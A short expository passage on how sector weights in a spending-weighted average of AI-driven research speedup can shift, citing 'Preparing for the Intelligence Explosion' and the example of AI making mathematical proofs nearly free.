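The weights can also change as AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a sector can shrink when it becomes more productive, if people don't want much more of what it produces. If AI made mathematical proofs almost free, mathematics could take up a smaller share of research spending, and its enormous speedup would count for less in an average weighted by spending.
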